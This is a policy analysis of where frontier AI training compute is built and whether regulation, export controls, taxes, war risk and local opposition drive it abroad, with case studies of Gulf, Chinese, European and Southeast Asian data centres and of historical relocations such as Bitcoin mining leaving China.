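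The last column of the table shows the effect on the link. A two-trillion-parameter model could then be trained over a line of 0.1 terabits a second, with about 6% of the time lost. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents.

Both results are for models much smaller than the ones in question. A model with two trillion parameters is 200 times the size of INTELLECT-1. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned, possibly more as the number of sites grows. A developer with billions of dollars of chips would rather pay for fast fibre than risk a worse model. The method matters more to a developer that cannot get a fast link.

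Within the United States, multi-site training already reduces the need for a single giant campus. A developer could train on four 250 MW sites instead of one gigawatt site, provided that it or its landlord controls fast fibre between them. Some companies are building new campuses near existing ones, which keeps the links short. For example, OpenAI's planned 2 GW site in Shackelford County is just across the county line from Abilene.

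A link across a national border, such as one from Ohio to Ontario, needs the same fibre as one from Ohio to Indiana. Oceans are harder to cross because undersea cables have few fibres. Google's Dunant cable, which opened between the United States and France in 2021, can carry about 250 terabits a second, so a link of 100 terabits a second would take about 40% of it. A rich company could build its own cable, though that takes years, or exchange data between sites less often.

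Multi-site training makes it easier to train abroad but does less to help a developer escape a rule at home. If a company trains one model half in Ohio and half in Ontario, American rules on training would presumably still apply to the Ohio half, and the company would also have to deal with a second government. To escape the American rules, it would have to move every site that does regulated work. Multi-site training helps it do so in stages, since it could assemble several medium-sized foreign sites instead of one very large one. It would still need the same total number of chips and amount of electricity outside the country.

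## 2025 and 2026: what other countries offered and what was built there

To move its training out of the United States, a developer would need foreign sites with enough chips and electricity. Governments and companies announced many such sites in 2025 and 2026, and a few of the plans were as large as anything in America. By the end of 2026 few were working, and those were small by American standards. The table compares six of the sites, using Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. It leaves out Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies rent many of the chips.

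| Site | Running in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Projected size | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 700 MW (third quarter of 2027) | Possibly ByteDance |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 351 MW (early 2028) | Not named |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei, China | 169 MW | 32,000 | No further growth | Probably Alibaba |
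| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | No further growth | Possibly OpenAI |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW | 46,000 | No further growth | Not named |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 | 0 | 1,000 MW (early 2028) | OpenAI |

The Norwegian and Australian figures come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. The five working sites together have 643 MW, about the same as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, but less than half its computing capacity. Other foreign sites exist. Epoch AI names a user without a caveat for only one site in the table, which has not opened.

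### China

American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so an American developer could not simply move its training there. The Chinese sites are more useful as evidence of how much a country can do with weaker chips and plenty of electricity. In August 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counted three Chinese sites among the 60 or so that Epoch AI was then tracking.

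Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, runs a campus in Zhangbei, a county near Beijing with a lot of wind and solar power. The county benefits from "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a government programme that has steered data centres towards places with spare energy since 2021. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the campus reached its present size in January 2026. An image from December 2025 shows snow in the fan openings of some of the chillers. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it, so the analysts concluded that those units were still off.

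Zhangbei has half the power of Colossus 1 but only about 190 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 810 at Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20 chips, so it is much better suited to serving Qwen to users than to training it. The campus has enough chips to train a model of GPT-4's size in a month, but there is no public evidence that Alibaba has done so.

A campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia is a stronger candidate for training. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that the owner, the data-centre company VNET, has described the campus as oriented towards large language models and said that it handles requests related to training. The campus uses Huawei chips. Epoch AI speculates that the user is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The first building took 15 months from land clearing to operation, about as long as the first at Abilene, though it has only 38 MW.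 Later buildings are taking about two years each. VNET hopes to have three clusters of about a gigawatt or more by 2036.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, doubled its computing capacity in August 2026, when a third building opened. One report suggests that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but in August Epoch AI could see only one more under construction, which it expects to open in 2028.

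DeepSeek's training sites are unknown. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, wrote that he had assumed the company's data centres were mostly in Hangzhou, its home city, or in Beijing. In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised data-centre jobs in Ulanqab, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 model was due later that month, so it cannot have been trained at a site that was still hiring people to build it. According to Oladimeji (2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the plan was for 1 GW, and that part of it would open by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not announced the project, and The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* notes that its cost and chip suppliers are unclear.

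Chips are a tighter constraint than electricity for all these plans. In 2025 authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in the far west, approved 39 data centres that were to hold more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. American rules restricted the sale of those chips to China (Tom's Hardware, *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*). Smugglers could have supplied some of them, but the approvals are weak evidence that they did. Chinese companies are also turning to their own chips. Alibaba and China Telecom have opened a site in Guangdong with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, which can both train and run models, according to Quartz (2026).

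Inner Mongolia had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing power in May 2026, and about a seventh of China's total computing power, according to official figures reported by China Daily. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second, and an H100 does about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic. If the officials counted in 16 bits, which is common in China, the region had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what Colossus 2 had a month later. On the same assumption, China had about 2.1 million, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimate implies. That is enough for large training runs, but Chinese developers would have to share it with all the country's other AI users.

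### The Gulf

The largest foreign offer came from the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42 leads the consortium building the campus and is working with Oracle, OpenAI and other partners on its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE.

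In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The American government was therefore a party to this move abroad.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave that date. But on 23 November Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site as under construction, and an undated entry in its satellite record describes two partly finished buildings and no computing power. No chips were known to be running there at the start of December.

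Epoch AI projects 1,000 MW and about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. The supply of chips could delay that. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. With the Blackwell chips used at Abilene, that is just enough for the first phase:

200 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 96,000 chips

Three years of purchases would total 300,000 chips. To supply 2 million H100-equivalents, each chip would have to match almost seven H100s, but a Blackwell chip matches only about 2.5. The forecast therefore depends on much faster chips or a larger allowance from the US government.

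The partners mostly describe Stargate UAE as a place to serve users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has spoken of exporting AI services. OpenAI could also train models there, since a gigawatt is more power than any of its present sites has, but it has announced no plan to do so. The best-known Emirati models, Falcon and Jais, were trained on rented chips or on machines in California.

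Saudi Arabia's plans are at an earlier stage. The state-backed company Humain aims to build more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule, according to a September report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain was then seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's average of $44 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost about $264 billion, so the first round would cover about 1%. Borrowing could stretch the money further, as it did for Anthropic's sites, but only if a creditworthy customer signs a lease.

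### Europe

Estimates usually put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity under 5%. According to Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, private investment in AI is nearly ten times higher in the United States than in the European Union, and American cloud companies have about 70% of the European cloud market. A developer who moved a training run to Europe would therefore probably rent from the same few companies as at home.

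The EU's main response is a plan for "AI gigafactories". In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The programme has fallen behind schedule. Five such sites filled with Blackwell chips would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents in total, less than Colossus 2 has now.

Private projects have moved faster. In Norway, which is outside the EU, the American company CoreWeave has had about 20,000 Blackwell chips running since July 2025 in a building built in 18 months. Epoch AI speculates that OpenAI uses them. At Sines, a Portuguese port with undersea cables and a former coal plant's grid connection, the British cloud company Nscale planned to install 12,600 Nvidia chips for Microsoft. That is about 32,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a lot of inference or a modest training run.

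Mistral, in France, is the European developer closest to the frontier. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna, so it is unclear where the final run took place. Mistral has since planned its own site of about 40 MW south of Paris. It is also a partner in a much larger French campus, with Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes that project as Europe's largest planned data-centre campus. None of the largest models has a stated training site in Europe.

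Europe is held back more by how long it takes to get power than by land or money. Despite its long grid queues, the United States is one of the fastest places in the world to get power, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A developer who leaves Ohio because of grid delays could therefore wait even longer in Europe.

### The pause of Stargate UK

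In September 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK, naming only one of its sites, Cobalt Park in north-east England. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

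The regulation was reportedly about copyright. The British government had intended to exempt AI training from copyright, but musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against the plan. In late March the government adopted a holding position that barred open use of copyrighted works for training, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. OpenAI paused the project about two weeks later, which fits its explanation.

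The project itself fits less well. Nscale had described its purpose as deploying OpenAI's technology in Britain, which mostly means running finished models, so a rule about training material should matter little there. The project was also small. OpenAI had committed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. If these were Blackwell chips, the first 8,000 would have needed about 17 MW and added roughly 1% to the computing capacity OpenAI already used. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the reference to regulation "laughable" because other European countries had similar copyright disputes.

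Energy costs are a better explanation, but probably not a sufficient one. With cooling, the first 8,000 chips would use about 190 gigawatt-hours a year. If British electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than American electricity, running them would cost an extra $19 million a year, or 2.6% of the roughly $740 million needed to build the site at Epoch AI's average price. OpenAI would notice that, but developers in Texas and Tennessee were then paying heavily for on-site gas plants to get power sooner.

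OpenAI was also cutting back before a planned public share offering. Bloomberg linked the pause to these cutbacks, as did Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, who told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was "tightening its risk profile" and suggested that it also wanted to press ministers for clearer support. The cutbacks are the explanation that best fits the evidence, because OpenAI had also dropped its plan to enlarge Abilene, where neither British copyright law nor British electricity prices applied. OpenAI had little to lose by pausing, because its agreement with the British government was non-binding and nobody had applied for planning permission or begun building new capacity at Cobalt Park.

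So a rule may have contributed to the decision, but no frontier training run left Britain. OpenAI had not planned one there.

### Invitations to Anthropic

European politicians made Anthropic several offers in 2026, each after a dispute between the company and the American government. In the first dispute, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered the government to cancel its contracts with the company and labelled it a "supply chain risk". A German Social Democrat then called this a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to bring the company to Europe, according to DW's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026). London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also invited the company to move to his city, City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports.

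The second dispute affected Europe directly. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not separate the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes governments looking for AI systems they control.

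In late June, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission asking it to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and a suitable set of values but did not say how the plan would work, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. The letter did not specify a subsidiary, a shareholding or a data centre, and it offered no site, chips or electricity.

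The Commission had not publicly replied to the letter when The Next Web wrote about it. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026), a German news report, described the chances of a move as slim. Washington lifted its restriction within weeks, which removed the immediate reason for the offer. There is no sign that Anthropic moved any of its computing, and its known large sites are all in the United States.

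Moving the training would not have freed Anthropic from the June order, which restricted who could use the models and applied wherever the company's chips were. Anthropic would have had to stop being subject to American law, and Toma doubts that even this would have been enough. A company based in Vienna would still need American chips and cloud services, which the US government could withhold.

### Theft, host governments and war

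A developer has its own reasons to worry about security abroad. Its most valuable asset is the file of model weights (the model's parameters). Even if the model had two trillion parameters, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second line could copy the file in less than an hour. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as states that might try to steal such files or sabotage the systems. Shared buildings add to the risk because other tenants' staff and equipment are close by. American regulators could set standards for access and staff screening at data centres in the United States, but Lawfare, a publication on security and law, points out that they have no jurisdiction over a data centre in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.

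A company that already serves its best model from foreign data centres has taken much of the security risk of training abroad, because those sites hold copies of the same weights. Training there would also expose its code, its data and unfinished versions of unreleased models. Brookings makes a similar distinction in an August 2026 analysis funded by Google's charitable arm. It is most concerned about sites where companies develop models, and it counts inference for research as part of that work.

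Host governments are another concern. Brookings notes that even close allies may have legal powers to demand data or make a company change how it operates. American critics of the new Gulf sites have worried mainly about China, and The Cipher Brief describes a fear of "backdoor" access to advanced chips and data. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, favoured continued cooperation with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing capacity.

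A country that hosts a large share of another's AI computing also gains bargaining power, because the sites are expensive and slow to replace. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips. European companies felt the effects of such dependence in June, when an American order shut off a service they were using.

Physical attack on data centres was mostly a theoretical risk until the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems then flooded some of the equipment. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon's cloud services in the region were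 still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base with American troops that Iran had already attacked. Being near the base may have looked like protection in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for the site, the first 200 MW alone would put about $7.6 billion of buildings and chips within Iran's range.

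The UAE responded by revising its plan for the 5 GW campus, six people told Reuters. Four said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. The changes under discussion include air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was proceeding as planned, and Reuters's sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection.

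A single training run could still use sites that are spread out, since fast fibre could connect them, but each site would need its own substation, cooling and defences. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect a site from a long campaign by cheap drones, and an enemy can also attack the power supply. Engineers can restart an interrupted run from a saved copy only if they still have chips to load it onto.

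The war has clearly changed what the Gulf states are building, but its effect on whether they build is less clear. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress in the UAE, and construction continued in both Gulf states. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat for the region, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for countries that had sold themselves as safe havens. The war's effect on where developers train will be clearer when OpenAI or another company chooses between Abu Dhabi and an American site for a large training run.

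### Trump's threat to penalise foreign sites

On 20 November 2026 President Trump added a risk for US companies that build abroad. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said at a White House press conference, then said that they could but would face "a tremendous tax" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*). He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". He also said his administration would stop a proposed data centre in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

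Trump made the statement shortly after midterm elections in which anger over data centres and electricity prices had helped the Democrats. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) makes the same connection. Trump urged American communities to demand money from developers instead of turning them away. The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the bill still needed House approval, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). If the threat is serious, a company could face local opposition to building at home and a penalty for building abroad.

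Trump's proposed tax on companies that build data centres abroad has no legal force so far. He said he had not yet told his officials about it. He did not say how the tax would work, when it would start, which companies would pay it or what legal authority he would use, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). A new tax would normally require an act of Congress. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle already have data centres abroad, and it is unclear whether he meant those as well as new ones. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) warned that the proposal could disrupt American developers' expansion overseas.

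A tax on American companies that build abroad would also miss some of the projects most relevant to training. G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI will only use them. Nscale, a British company, was to supply the chips for Stargate UK. Unless the tax also covered renting, a developer could avoid it by renting from a foreign owner. The US government has more direct control in the Gulf, where the supply of Nvidia chips already depends on its agreement. In the same week as Trump's statement, his administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, aimed at Chinese companies that train models on them.

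## Cases in which rules moved computing, and cases in which they did not

The American rules of November 2026 on remote access respond to about three years of Chinese developers renting chips in South-East Asia that they could not buy at home. Their move abroad is the clearest known case of a rule sending large-scale AI training across a border. Rules have also moved other kinds of computing, and those cases help to show how operators react when a government bans an activity, delays a project or makes it more expensive.

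### Chinese developers in Malaysia and Indonesia

Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but about the same arithmetic power. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 116,000 of them in a year. The United States then tightened its export rules, and developers in China that obeyed them had to train on much weaker chips. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips at 55 to 75% below the H100. A developer would need two to four of them to replace one H100, plus extra electricity and networking.

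The export rules applied to shipping chips, not to using them over a network. In most cases a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips from an operator in Malaysia, according to Caijing, a Chinese business magazine. Washington may have left this gap open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the gap let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, protected the market share of American cloud companies, and preserved leverage for later.

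Reports of training abroad began to appear in 2025. That March, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). In November, The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reported that the models were Qwen and Doubao, and that the companies were using data centres leased from non-Chinese companies based in Singapore and Malaysia.

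In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot of training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, had just impressed evaluators. These runs count as inferred because the claims come from the press and an American official with an interest in the dispute, not from the developers or the owners of the sites.

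The table lists four places where Chinese companies are known or suspected to rent chips. The last two figures assume that each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

| Site | Operator | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | DayOne | Possibly ByteDance | 584,000 (October 2026) |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | Not named | 84,000 (July 2026) |
| Malaysia, exact site not named | Aolani Cloud | ByteDance, reportedly | About 90,000 (planned) |
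| Indonesia, exact site not named | Indosat | INF Tech, reportedly | About 5,800 |

The Nusajaya campus is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 282,000 H100-equivalents and 240 MW of IT power in early April 2026. By October it had reached 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 MW, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. Its computing capacity was then more than twice that of the three Chinese campuses in the previous table combined. At that size, it would have been the largest known site in the world in December 2025.

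Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. ByteDance is a reasonable guess for the user. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that it is DayOne's largest customer, and ChinaTalk refers to a large ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor. Oracle also leases its site on Batam, an island near Singapore, from DayOne. Bloomberg's sources said the plots there could support at least 120 MW, while Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* puts the site's current IT power at 72 MW and forecasts no growth.

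The two smaller clusters have very different renters. ByteDance's plan with Aolani covers about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Those chips could complete about five training runs of GPT-4's size in a month. INF Tech, a start-up whose founder heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, would need about three months for one such run on its 2,304 chips. 3DTested reports that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought INF Tech's servers for about $100 million after the supplier had lined up INF Tech as the customer.

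Nobody has published the share of Chinese AI training that takes place abroad, but the share of computing capacity rented abroad gives a rough idea. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, which is 37% of the total available to them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, has a lower estimate for 2026, which Garcia Herrero gives as 23%. She adds that about two thirds of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia. If so, the region has between 15 and 25% of the computing capacity available to Chinese companies.

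Training probably moved more than those percentages indicate. People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies had compromised by training abroad and running the finished models at home. These people deal more often with companies that go abroad than with those that stay, so "many" may be an overstatement. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle to training abroad than distance. Such limits would keep some work at home, especially fine-tuning on users' conversations.

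The move took between one and three years. Johor's contracted data-centre capacity rose from less than 400 MW at the end of 2023, just after the rules tightened, to more than 2.3 GW by mid-2026, according to Structure Research figures in Caijing. Demand for AI was rising everywhere at the time, and part of that capacity serves American and local customers. But Chinese developers went abroad for chips rather than power, since Inner Mongolia was offering them plenty of power.

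The November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced, removes most of the advantage of going abroad. As Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains, suppliers now need a licence to serve companies with headquarters in China from a data centre anywhere in the world, if its computing power exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

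One H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

Threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Even INF Tech's cluster is several times over the limit. A Chinese company could not avoid the restriction by moving its computing from Johor to Japan, because the restriction now depends on where the company is headquartered. A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from that part if they file monthly reports, but Oracle would still need a licence to serve ByteDance.

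It is too early to know what computing the rule will move. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days after it takes effect to get a licence, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027 at the earliest. Some companies reacted before the announcement. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese firms were trying to reserve capacity abroad, though Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the report relies on three unnamed people.

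Investors have become cautious. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant in Johor says that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. S&P has warned, according to Caixin, that lower rents and lost tenants may make it harder for operators to service their debts. A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed in the region "may not happen". That figure probably overstates the loss of real projects, because the source also said operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price.

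The buildings and chips already in Johor will probably stay there. If Chinese tenants cannot get licences, American cloud companies may take over the space, a possibility Garcia Herrero lists among the things to watch. ByteDance could keep using some of its machines, since the rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. The training would have to go back to weaker chips in China or stop growing.

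### Singapore's halt and Johor's growth

In 2019, when data centres were using scarce land and about 7% of the country's electricity, Singapore stopped approving new ones. Existing centres could keep operating, so the rule restricted only companies that wanted to build. Those companies could easily build across a narrow strait in Johor instead, close enough to serve customers in Singapore without a noticeable delay.

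Singapore reopened applications for new data centres in 2022 on strict terms. Introl's *Singapore and Southeast Asia emerge as global AI infrastructure hubs* reports that new sites had to keep their energy overhead (PUE) at 1.3 or lower, and that the government awarded a first 80 MW to four operators, chosen from more than 20 proposals. ByteDance was part of one winning group. The 80 MW was about a sixth of the power now running at DayOne's Johor campus.

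Johor went from 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021 to more than 1,500 MW in 2024, according to DC Byte figures in Fortune (2025). The dates don't fit displacement from Singapore very well. Two years after Singapore's halt began, Johor still had almost no capacity, though the pandemic may have delayed some building. Most of the growth came after Singapore had reopened, when ChatGPT had raised demand for AI chips and Chinese companies were looking for places to rent them.

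In June 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that Oracle's business with ByteDance had made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* adds that building costs are lower in Malaysia. Both explanations are compatible with the halt also having played a part. Singapore's limits kept the growth out of Singapore, and Chinese demand for American chips explains most of the growth's size. Singapore is so short of land that some of the building would have gone to Johor without any rule.

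The companies had no reason to leave Singapore, so they kept their head offices and contracts there and put their machines in neighbouring countries. According to Caijing, customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, up from 15% at the end of 2023, but more than 99% of the chips they buy end up in other countries.

### Bitcoin miners leave China

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, in which specialised machines compete at a repetitive calculation to earn new coins. The central government called for a crackdown in May, several provinces ordered miners to shut down in June, and a national ban followed in September. Miners in China stood to lose their whole business. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the effect through the internet addresses of miners who had joined large pools.

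| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The world's total Bitcoin mining power fell by 38% in June 2021 and was back near its old peak by the end of the year. No AI cluster has moved between countries at that speed. China's recorded share for August was zero, which is too low. Cambridge's researchers suspected that miners in China had hidden their locations for a while and then stopped, which would explain why the recorded share jumped back to more than 20%. About half of China's share left the country, and the rest went underground. Some of the growth in American mining came from new machines that had never been in China.

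A mining machine is much easier to move than an AI cluster. It weighs about 15 kilograms, draws about 3 kilowatts, works independently of other machines and exchanges little data. An owner could unplug a few thousand machines, put them on a cargo plane and restart them in a shed with fans and a power supply. If half of them arrived late, the rest could earn money in the meantime.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips often come in racks of 72 that weigh well over a tonne and draw about 120 kilowatts. They need liquid cooling and a fast network, and a large run can't start until most of the cluster is working. American export rules may also prevent the owner from shipping the chips to its preferred country. Installation can be quick if a building and electricity are available, since xAI did it in Memphis in four months.

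Many cryptocurrency miners moved to Kazakhstan at around the same time for its cheap coal power. Their demand helped cause power shortages, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut them off. A developer planning to move a gigawatt of training would have to ask whether the new host could keep supplying it, and whether voters there would accept the effect on their bills.

### Tax exemptions and refusals in the United States

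American states compete for data centres mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The exemption is valuable because servers cost far more than the buildings, and owners replace them every few years. Virginia charges 6% in the northern part of the state, where most of its data centres are, so without the exemption a company would pay about $600 million on $10 billion of servers. The exemption cost Virginia about $900 million in tax in the 2023 financial year.

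The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which audits state programmes for Virginia's legislature, estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. If that is right, a tax of about 6% on equipment is enough to send most projects to another state. The estimate depends on JLARC's judgement of what companies would have done without the exemption, which it could not observe. It may be too high, because many customers want to be near Northern Virginia's dense fibre network and existing campuses. But most other states offer a similar exemption, so a company could avoid the tax by building in one of them.

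The choice of Texas over California is harder to attribute to a single cause. Texas exempts large data centres from its 6.25% state sales tax. California has no comparable exemption and charges at least 7.25%, and its industrial electricity costs roughly three times as much. Texas also had cheap gas, quick permits and the substation at Abilene. Any one of these advantages might have been enough to decide the choice. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, but none of the ten large sites listed earlier is in California. The state's 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI models can't have caused this, because crews in Abilene had begun clearing land more than a year before the governor signed it.

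Local refusals are the most direct obstacle. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed by local opponents between May 2024 and March 2025. Several projects survived being blocked.

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a Stargate campus that Related Digital planned for Oracle and OpenAI. Related and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. A long lawsuit against the developer was a serious risk for a township with a small budget, and the township settled within weeks. The project went ahead on the same fields.

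In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, switched to a design that needs far less water, and arranged to buy power from the local utility. Two months later, after residents objected, Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, a few miles from its Fairwater campus. It said it would look for another site in the same part of the state.

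Environmental rules also had little effect on location. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line, and Oracle's partners in New Mexico changed their generators but kept their site. None of these projects went abroad, and only xAI's power plant changed states. Developers who looked for another site usually wanted to keep the grid connection, fibre and contractors that had drawn them to the area.

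This option gets weaker if opposition spreads. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres that would have lasted until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Legislators in New York, Georgia and several other states also proposed statewide pauses that year. In September 2025 a poll by the energy news site Heatmap found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% would oppose one. A Gallup poll in the spring of 2026 found that about seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their area. The questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the apparent rise in opposition is consistent with the midterm campaigns that autumn.

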